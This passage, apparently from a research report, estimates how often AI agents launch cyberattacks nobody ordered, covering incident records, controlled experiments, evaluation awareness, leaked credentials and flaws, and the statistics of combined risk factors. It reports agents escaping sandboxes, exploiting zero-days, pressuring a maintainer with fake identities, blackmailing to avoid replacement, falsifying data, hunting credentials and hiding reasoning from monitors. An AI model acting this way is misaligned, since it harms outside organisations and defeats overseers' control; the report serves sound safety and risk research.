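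The agents differed most in how they reached outside systems. Some broke out of a sandbox, some had a connection nobody had meant to give them, and others had permission to use the web. Their skill also varied. The July attack on Hugging Face stands out for its use of zero-days, while most of the other agents used credentials they found or simple weaknesses.

No case clearly lacks any of the six preconditions, but that is weak support for the list. The list came from assuming a successful attack and working backwards, so successful attacks will almost inevitably fit it. The table is more useful for showing that an attack nobody ordered does not require a group of agents, a zero-day, an escape from a sandbox or an instruction to hack something.

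Most of these agents did have a blocked task. The flag was out of reach, the website denied access to the data, or the class was full. People routinely give agents tasks with obstacles, although OpenAI's phrase "impossible tasks" makes blocked tasks sound peculiar to badly built tests.

### The runs in which nothing happened

Every row in the table is an attack, so the table can't tell us how much any condition raises the risk. Suppose that safeguards were off in nine out of ten recorded attacks. If they were also off in 90% of all runs, the record would give no reason to think that safeguards help. If they were off in only 1% of all runs, the comparison would be:

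(0.9 / 0.01) ÷ (0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 890

An attack would then be about 890 times as likely without safeguards. The ten attacks fit either conclusion. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks are more informative because they include the tasks that agents did not discuss.

Anthropic's searches partly show how rare the combination was. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that had led to a break-in. Anthropic then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a seventh such run, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read more closely, and Claude found no other cases as serious as the four already known.

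Most of these uneventful runs probably lacked some of the conditions. The 481 million include tests unrelated to hacking and logs from helper agents. Anthropic has not published how many runs combined an open connection, an unreachable target and no stated limits. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the combination led to an attack.

In an experiment, Anthropic rebuilt a version of the Mythos 5 scenario, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment still suggests that attacks can be common once the right conditions are in place, even if those conditions rarely occur.

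### How cases become public

The known cases are also a skewed sample of the attacks that occurred. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and its first search missed the earliest. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review, recorded it internally by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. On 11 August, before that disclosure, Axios called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

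Outside researchers found the wiki messages by looking for them. In an account quoted by Willison, they say they asked an AI model which kinds of old website an agent might be able to write to, then searched for examples. One researcher told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

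Many incidents appear to remain unpublished. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI for a full list. His letter quotes an OpenAI employee's remark, first published by Time magazine, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Information Age reported from the Australian inquiry that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. Only a handful of those incidents have been publicly described in any detail, and some of the rest may be much milder than a break-in.

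The table is therefore biased towards companies that keep transcripts, search them and publish the results, and towards tests, where such transcripts exist. A company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

### Rare per run, but not per year

Measured per run, the combination was rare. Anthropic's first review found an attack in about one of every 23,500 runs. Dividing all seven attacking runs by the 481 million transcripts gives a rate of about one in 69 million. The two rates differ almost entirely because of what each one counts, but both are small.

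A low probability of an attack per run does not make attacks rare per year, because the expected number of attacks is that probability multiplied by the number of runs, and large laboratories carry out enormous numbers of runs. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of them. If one billion runs affected 100 organisations, that would be one organisation for every ten million runs. At that rate, a laboratory with a million runs a day would affect another organisation every ten days on average. This is only an illustration, since a single run can affect several organisations and many runs can attack the same one.

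The public record supports the same conclusion without any assumptions about the number of runs. The seven laboratory cases in the table took place between January and July 2026, an average of one a month, and came from just two companies. The true rate could be higher because there are gaps in disclosure.

OpenAI's word fits best if it refers only to the kind of attack that Hugging Face suffered, with hundreds of agents working together. One such attack is on record, and a single event in a year is weak evidence of the underlying rate. If such attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, the standard 95% interval would run from about 0.025 to 5.6 attacks a year, or from one every 40 years to one every nine or ten weeks. The rate is unlikely to be steady, however, because both the models and OpenAI's monitoring have changed since July.

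## How much do the task and the instructions matter?

In one set of simulations, telling an agent more clearly that the internet was off limits cut how often it attacked by a factor of about thirty. Impossible tasks probably make attacks more frequent, but how much is less certain. Experiments can measure these effects because, unlike the published incidents, they include the runs in which the agent stayed within bounds.

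### Changing one instruction

The basic method is to keep the model the same and change one feature of its situation, such as the task, the wording of the prompt or the agent's permissions. Researchers run each version many times, and the share of runs in which the agent goes out of bounds estimates the model's propensity to do so in that version. Comparing the shares for two versions shows the effect of the change.

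The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in this way before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Each run simulated a hard hacking test in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated the result of every command, so Astra could not reach a real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people install. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for two versions of the instructions. The intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming the runs are independent.

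| What the instructions said about the internet | Runs with out-of-bounds attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| More explicitly off limits | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also considered scope when the instructions left it open. It did so in its written reasoning every time in a set of transcripts where out-of-bounds behaviour was more likely, but it often went on to attack targets on the internet. The clearer wording may have worked by leaving Astra less room to interpret the scope in a convenient way.

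Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers results that AISI published later in September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The other account gives Astra's rate as 12%. Neither account explains the difference, but AISI may have changed the test in between. In both, a stricter statement of scope made the attacks rare but did not eliminate them.

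The replies an agent receives also matter. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. In 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which it sometimes identified as automated in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

### System prompts, reasons and false assurances

OpenAI reported a more than hundredfold reduction, for its commercial products, in how often a model compromises off-limits infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That reduction came from changing more than one thing at once. The baseline used the short, generic system prompts (standing instructions) that OpenAI gives research models in evaluations. The commercial prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

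This preliminary result needs an independent repeat. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the wording. It also names the product as Codex, its coding agent, in one passage and as ChatGPT in another. A hundredfold reduction is also hard to measure. From a baseline of 50%, it would leave one attack in every 200 runs, so a reliable estimate would take many hundreds of runs. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of runs.

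Explaining why something is harmful can also change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. It falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the ordinary rate, it would have falsified labels in about 34 of those runs. The samples are large enough to show that the explanation made a difference, although the task tested data falsification, not hacking.

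Inaccurate instructions can add to the danger. According to Anthropic, the prompts behind Claude's four break-ins said that it had no internet access and that the setting was a simulation. OpenAI's models received the same false assurance about internet access in Irregular's tests. One of them exploited a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real address, then used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI believes the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. A rule against attacking real systems gives little protection when the agent has good reason to think its targets are simulated.

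### Impossible tasks and long runs

The best figures on impossible tasks come from the July incident, in which unsolved ExploitGym tasks were about 47 times as likely as solved ones to come up on the message board. That ratio doesn't show what share of agents with an unsolved task joined the board, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that OpenAI spread 50,000 agents evenly over the tasks and that 93% of the 1,200 agents on the board had unsolved ones, in line with the tasks they discussed. Since 22% of the tasks are unsolved, about 10% of agents with unsolved tasks (1,116 of 11,000) would have joined the board, compared with 0.2% of agents with solved tasks (84 of 39,000). The first share would be 25% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 6% if it launched 90,000. In all three cases, most agents with an unsolved task never joined the board.

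OpenAI counted the unsolved tasks because the ExploitGym paper had warned that some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's results imply that at most 22% are impossible, since any task a model has genuinely solved must be possible.

Some of the 47-fold ratio may reflect how long the agents ran rather than the impossibility of the task itself. An agent that can't finish its task keeps running, which gives it more time to explore the sandbox and come across the board. Longer reasoning also made agents more likely to join.

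A larger budget gives an agent more chances to try something forbidden, but it also makes the agent more capable, so its effect can be interpreted in two ways. AISI found that raising the compute limit changes the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. To separate the two influences, an experiment would have to give the same model both solvable and impossible tasks with the same budget, and then vary the budget.

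OpenAI has since tested models under deliberate pressure. For a subset of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent had no authority to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved its assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without their production safeguards. Because OpenAI chose only the hardest tasks, the test doesn't show how much worse the models behave on near-impossible tasks than on ordinary ones.

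Agents also try to work around milder obstacles. In another of OpenAI's tests, set in various professional workplaces, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and the tests left out safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. But access-denied errors are common, and the Medicare break-in also came after access was refused.

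### A test on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents had a hard task and a real internet connection. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. It did not explain how they could use the internet.

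The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI documented came from ten of the runs and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. That average hides large differences between models.

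| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A different mix of models would have produced a different overall rate. The interval is also too narrow because the runs influenced one another. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

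According to AISI, a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. An apparently impossible task may therefore contribute to this behaviour, but it isn't required. AISI's summary doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of run, so the size of the effect is unknown.

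### Factors that interact

Changing one factor at a time can miss a danger that only appears when two factors coincide. A factorial experiment avoids this by testing combinations. The rates in this example are invented:

| | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Internet off limits | 1% | 2% |
| Internet not mentioned | 2% | 30% |

Starting from the safest combination, either change alone adds one percentage point. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would give 3%. The rate is instead 30%, and the extra 27 points are the interaction effect:

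30 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 27

If a laboratory tested impossible tasks only when the internet was off limits, and tested instructions that didn't mention the internet only with solvable tasks, it would conclude that neither the task nor the instructions mattered much.

OpenAI has published a two-by-two comparison, although it concerns office work. It placed agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. Every task could be completed safely. In some runs the agent received a confirmation policy, which set out when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI counted the runs with misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data.

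| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy lowered the rate by 10.8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.4 for Astra. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, without the policy, lowered it by 15.4 points. Subtracting both 10.8 and 15.4 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without the policy would give −7.4%, which is impossible. If each change instead reduced the rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the combination would have a rate of 1.4%, but OpenAI observed 3.0%.

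GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases. The policy alone reduced this to 7.4%, the newer model alone to 6.8%, and the two together to 4.3%. A forecaster who multiplied the benefits of the two safeguards would overestimate their combined effect, probably because both prevent many of the same mistakes. Very few of the failures resembled hacking, since agents circumvented restrictions in at most 0.4% of cases.

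Larger studies need a statistical model because the combinations multiply quickly. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of a model's situation affect unsanctioned behaviour. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The researchers therefore used Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate the contribution of each feature from all the runs together. For a yes-or-no outcome and two features, a common form is:

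log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here p is the probability of the unsanctioned action, and each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The term b₁₂ measures the interaction. If we leave it out, we assume that each feature multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

Across 11 test environments, some of the largest effects came from prompts that gave the model instructions about its goal, told it to act independently or not to, or discouraged actions that humans would disapprove of. Conflicts between goals also had a large effect. These are averages over many settings, so they could miss a combination that is dangerous in only one setting.

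AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* presents this work partly as a response to critics of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately searching for bad behaviour. A researcher who keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves shows that the behaviour is possible but learns little about how common it is.

In one study, Anthropic gave 16 models harmless business goals in imaginary companies, then threatened to replace them or made their goals conflict with the company's new direction. In at least some cases, models from every developer turned to malicious acts such as blackmail when there was no other way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options, so the rates of malicious acts in the study are a poor guide to how often models would commit them in ordinary offices.

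### Models that suspect a test

AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model recognising that it is being tested and changing its behaviour as a result. Signs that a model has recognised a test are common. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

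This can bias a measured rate in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it expects someone to judge its conduct, or worse if it thinks its targets are fictional. AISI raises the second possibility about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems.

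Claude broke into real systems during Irregular's tests after misjudging them as simulated, which is a reason not to dismiss the rate. Safety depends on how often a model mistakes a real target for a simulated one, and a simulation cannot measure this directly. AISI is running follow-up experiments on how Astra's suspicions affect its actions, and has built a testing tool that imitates real deployments more closely.

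Researchers also have to infer from a model's writing whether it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model may therefore suspect a test even if it never mentions one in the transcript.

### From tests to ordinary use

The comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra show how much a propensity depends on the setting.

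| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers in workplace tasks | Tried to get round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Hardest ExploitGym tasks | Attacked a planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated message board | Followed improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | Completed an attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Received a severe misalignment flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |

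Astra does better in four of the tests and much worse in AISI's simulation. One possible reason is that AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more capable hacker. But Help Net Security reports that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate. OpenAI's training, which penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, may also have carried over to some temptations and not to others. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero on the planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

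The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the final turn of every conversation, using the production harness and system prompt. Another language model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's for severe misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without approval.

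Voiced suspicion of being tested does not seem to explain why Astra had fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed that awareness.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the replayed tasks is about 400 times lower than its rate on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The two tests count different things, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers. Even so, the gap is too large to use the rate from a hacking test as an estimate for an office assistant. The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold across different tasks. Clearer limits reduced misbehaviour in both AISI's hacking simulation and OpenAI's simulated offices, which had little else in common.

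AI systems also misbehave outside tests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience analysed more than 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found nearly 700 incidents in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or took covert or deceptive actions. That is about 4 incidents per 100 transcripts, but it is not a rate for ordinary use because people tend to post conversations that surprised them.

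Although Astra improved overall on the replayed tasks, the monitor flagged it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, when a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

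## How likely is an agent to find an exposed credential or an unpatched flaw?

An agent is almost certain to find an opening if any one of several thousand systems will serve its purpose. If it needs one particular system, the probability can be a thousand times smaller. The two cases are easy to confuse because most published figures on leaked passwords and software flaws describe neither directly.

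### One particular target, or any target

Which case applies depends on the agent's aim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face specifically, but when they were only looking for less restricted internet access, many other machines would have worked as well as the Modal customer's sandbox.

Let p be the probability that one target has an opening, and n the number of targets that the agent can check. A single target has no opening with probability 1 − p. If the targets are independent, the probability that none of them has an opening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. This gives:

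P(at least one opening) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance that a given target has an opening (p) is 0.001 and the number of targets (n) is 5,000, the probability that every target is closed is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The agent has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one opening, although the chance for a target chosen in advance is still 0.1%. The chance of finding at least one passes 50% at 693 targets and 95% at about 3,000. A single run can cover that many targets. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 in one run.

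The formula also applies inside an organisation, which has many machines and accounts. If each of 1,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of an opening, the organisation has a 63% chance of at least one. It therefore has to be clear whether an estimate of p is for a machine, an account or a whole company.

### When targets share software

Many organisations run the same products, so a single flaw can expose all of them at once. The table keeps p at 0.001 for each of the 5,000 targets and changes only how much their products overlap.

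| Source of the openings | Chance of at least one opening | Targets open when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Each target's own mistakes | 99.3% | Usually a handful |
| 50 products, each used by 100 targets | 4.9% | At least 100 |
| One product used by every target | 0.1% | All 5,000 |

The average number of open targets is five in every row. When targets share weaknesses, they tend to be open at the same time, so an agent usually finds no openings and occasionally finds every target open.

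Real targets fall between these extremes because they also have weaknesses of their own, such as a leaked password. If half of each target's 0.1% chance comes from one flaw common to all of them and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one opening is 92%. Shared software greatly changes that chance only when it accounts for nearly all of the risk.

An attack on Oracle's business software shows the bunching. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that extortionists exploited Oracle E-Business Suite as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, so even customers who always patched promptly were vulnerable. A year later, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, and hit hundreds of organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. For users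 of such a product, p is far above its yearly average in the weeks around the discovery of a flaw.

### What breach statistics measure

The best-known figures on how intruders get in come from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% in the previous report. The share that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%.

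These percentages describe organisations that intruders had already breached. They give the probability that a breached organisation had a flaw, but estimating an agent's chances requires the probability that a target has one. If every organisation halved its number of exposed credentials and unpatched flaws, there might be half as many breaches, but the percentages would stay the same.

Verizon's figure on patching is closer to what an estimator needs. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, down from 38% a year earlier. A company that patches 99 servers and forgets one has not fully fixed the flaw, so the share of machines open to attack could be lower than 74%, though one unpatched server may be enough for an intruder.

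### Credentials left in public

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts the credentials that programmers have left in public code. The company, which sells tools for detecting them, found 28,649,024 new ones on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It estimates that there were 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of code changes), or about 68 for every new credential. The total includes 1,275,105 credentials for AI services, up 81%.

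According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, 64% of the valid credentials leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026. The summary also links the growth in leaks to AI coding tools. It reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked a credential, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. The tool may not be the whole cause, because people who use such tools may also differ from other programmers.

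With this many exposed credentials, an agent that can use anyone's is almost certain to find a way in. An agent with one target needs a credential that belongs to that target, still works and gives enough access. The user credentials in the July attack, for example, did not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems. A count of GitHub commits would also have missed them, because they came from a public dataset.

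### Published flaws and exploited flaws

Most published flaws never appear in a known attack. Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August.

That share is low partly because the flaws are new. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST white paper, estimates that attackers had exploited 1.5% of the flaws published between March 2023 and January 2025. Its estimate for all flaws on record, some dating back to 1980, is 14.6%, although the older data are less reliable.

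The share also depends on which flaws attackers choose to exploit. A human intruder with limited time has reason to pick the most rewarding flaws and ignore the rest, even though those may also work. If an agent can try many more flaws with little extra effort, one in 431 will understate the share it could exploit.

In Google's separate count of zero-days, Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The monthly average rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 in August alone. Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine, so that month accounts for much of the increase.

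Exploited flaws of all kinds rose more sharply, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves flaws that were already public, which rose from 2.5 a month to seven. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code. The increase is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

These totals include only detected zero-days. Charrier and colleagues warn that attacks on routers and similar devices are probably undercounted because most of those devices cannot run the usual monitoring software. The totals also count flaws rather than victims, and one zero-day in a popular product can expose thousands of organisations.

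### Days to exploit and days to patch

Once a flaw is public, owners have to patch it before an intruder exploits it. Google observed one group of attackers exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The PaperCut campaign also began four days after disclosure. The typical interval is longer. According to Flashpoint, a security company quoted by the website Live in the Future, the time to exploit a known flaw fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025.

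Patching is slow by comparison with the fastest attacks. Hive Security (2026), a blog that summarises Verizon's report, gives a median of 43 days to patch a known exploited flaw fully, up from 32. If organisations finish patching at a steady rate, the share still exposed after t days is:

0.5^(t/43)

This gives 94% after four days and 89% after a week. The true shares may be higher. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, so the 43-day median probably leaves out the ones they never finished fixing.

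### Two tools for estimating exploitation

Defenders can look up the estimated probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given flaw in the next 30 days. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) updates this estimate daily for every flaw with a CVE number. A team within FIRST, an international forum of incident responders, introduced EPSS in 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*. The estimates come from a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs, trained on attacks that a few security companies detected on their customers' networks.

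An EPSS score of 0.05 means a 5% chance that the flaw turns up in an observed attack on at least one target. The chance that attackers use it against a particular company is usually much lower.

EPSS also does not use prior exploitation of a flaw as an input, because including it made the model worse at predicting new exploitation. As a result, the scores are too low for flaws that attackers are known to use.

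Mell and Spring propose a second metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which looks backwards. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. The version for daily scores, LEV2, is:

LEV2 ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁/30) × (1 − s₂/30) × … × (1 − sₜ/30)

Here s₁ is the score on the first day and sₜ is the score on the latest day. Dividing by 30 spreads each 30-day probability over single days. To save computing time, the standard version uses one score for each 30-day window without dividing it by 30, and scales down the last score if its window is incomplete. Both versions use the any-target calculation, with time periods instead of targets.

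Many small scores can therefore add up to a high probability. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16 in 20 consecutive windows, yet its LEV probability was 0.70.

The multiplication assumes independence. By the chain rule, each factor should be the probability of no exploitation in one window, given none in any earlier window. Mell and Spring use one minus the EPSS score instead. This is exact if the score is correct for flaws that attackers have not yet exploited. But the model has no data on which flaws those are, so its score may be an average over exploited and unexploited flaws.

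Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 0.05 in 20 successive windows. The formula gives each flaw a 64% chance of past exploitation. If attackers use the same five flaws in every window and ignore the other 95, the score of 0.05 is correct on average in each window, but attackers have exploited only 5% of the flaws.

Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, arguing that past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely. In this example, that same tendency makes LEV far too high. They acknowledge that its margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it are not public. They found that a list of every flaw with a LEV probability above 0.1 would cover at most 60% of CISA's list. LEV is more useful for estimating how many flaws attackers have exploited than for showing that a particular flaw is safe.

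### Flaws that are on no list

EPSS, LEV and CISA's list cover only flaws that somebody has reported. An agent that looks up known flaws has the same limit, but one that can discover new flaws does not. Let k be the probability that a target has a known opening, and u the probability that the agent discovers a usable new flaw there in the time it has. If the two are independent:

P(opening) = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − u)

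Closing every known opening sets k to zero and leaves u unchanged. In the example with 5,000 independent targets, suppose known openings account for nine-tenths of the 0.1% chance and undiscovered flaws for the rest. Closing all the known openings would reduce the chance for a named target from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the chance of finding an opening somewhere would fall only from 99.3% to 39%.

The value of u is no longer negligible for the strongest agents. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in July 2026, and Hacktron AI, a research agent, discovered the BeyondTrust flaw. In May, Google described in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Google may have stopped the attacker before a planned large-scale attack.

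There is little sign yet that criminals commonly make such discoveries. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who offers two possible explanations. Either AI models cannot yet find important zero-days on a wide scale or, less likely in his view, attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. The July attack suggests a third possibility, that the most capable models can find them but few criminals have such models without safeguards.

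AI can also find flaws for defenders to repair before an intruder discovers them. Google reports that half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their agents. Each repair lowers u, but publishing the flaw raises k for anyone who hasn't installed the patch, as happened with BeyondTrust. The net effect depends on how quickly users install patches.

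### From an opening to a break-in

An agent needs skill to exploit an opening. AISI tests that skill on cyber ranges, such as the two it used in July 2026. A range is built to have a way through, so success there shows what an agent can do when openings exist, but not how many real networks have them. ExploitGym has a similar limit because each task specifies the flaw in advance.

Even an agent with modest skill benefits from having many targets. If it can use only three in ten of the openings it finds, its chance of finding a usable one in a named target falls from 0.1% to 0.03%. Across 5,000 independent targets, it still has a 78% chance of finding at least one.

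Results from a range can understate the danger, because an agent that fails with one computing budget may succeed with a larger one. They can also overstate it, because real targets may have defences that the range lacks, such as the human reviewer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious code in July.

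## Why is it wrong to multiply the separate probabilities?

Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. In the main example below, which has four conditions, the product is about 200 times too low.

The mistake is using a condition's overall frequency where the chain rule requires its frequency given the earlier conditions. This is easy to do because overall frequencies are easier to find. A laboratory may know how often its classifiers are off and how often its agents have internet access without having counted the runs in which both were true.

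The product also depends on how finely the analyst divides the problem. Six conditions at 10% each multiply to one in a million. If the analyst splits one of them into two 10% conditions that almost always occur together, such as "the agent can reach the internet" and "the agent can open a public web page", the product falls to one in ten million, although the danger is the same.

### The range of possible answers

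The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are the lowest and highest joint probabilities that a set of separate probabilities allows. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n conditions) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because the conditions can't all occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. The lower bound follows from the probability that each condition is absent, which is 1 − p for a condition with probability p. The probability that at least one condition is absent can't exceed the sum of these, so the probability that all the conditions are present is at least 1 minus that sum.

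If four conditions each have a 10% probability, their probabilities sum to 0.4. Subtracting 3 gives a negative number, so the lower bound on the joint probability is zero, and the upper bound is 10%. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, very near the bottom of that range. The product can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points, but too low by a factor of up to 1,000.

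Multiplying the probabilities is less misleading when the conditions are common. If four conditions each have a 90% probability, the probability that all four occur together is between 60% and 90%, and the product is 66%. The worst errors occur when each condition is uncommon, because the product is then very small and looks most reassuring.

### One decision that sets several conditions

Take four of the preconditions: a capable model, an aim that an attack serves, missing safeguards and reach. Suppose that 5% of a laboratory's runs are cyber evaluations, in which each condition holds with probability 0.8. In the other 95%, each holds with probability of about 0.063. Within each type of run, the conditions are independent. The overall probability of each condition is then:

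0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 = 0.10

The joint probability is:

0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.063⁴ = 0.0205

Each condition still holds in 10% of all runs, but all four coincide in about 2%.

| How the four conditions are related | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| They never all coincide (lower bound) | 0% |
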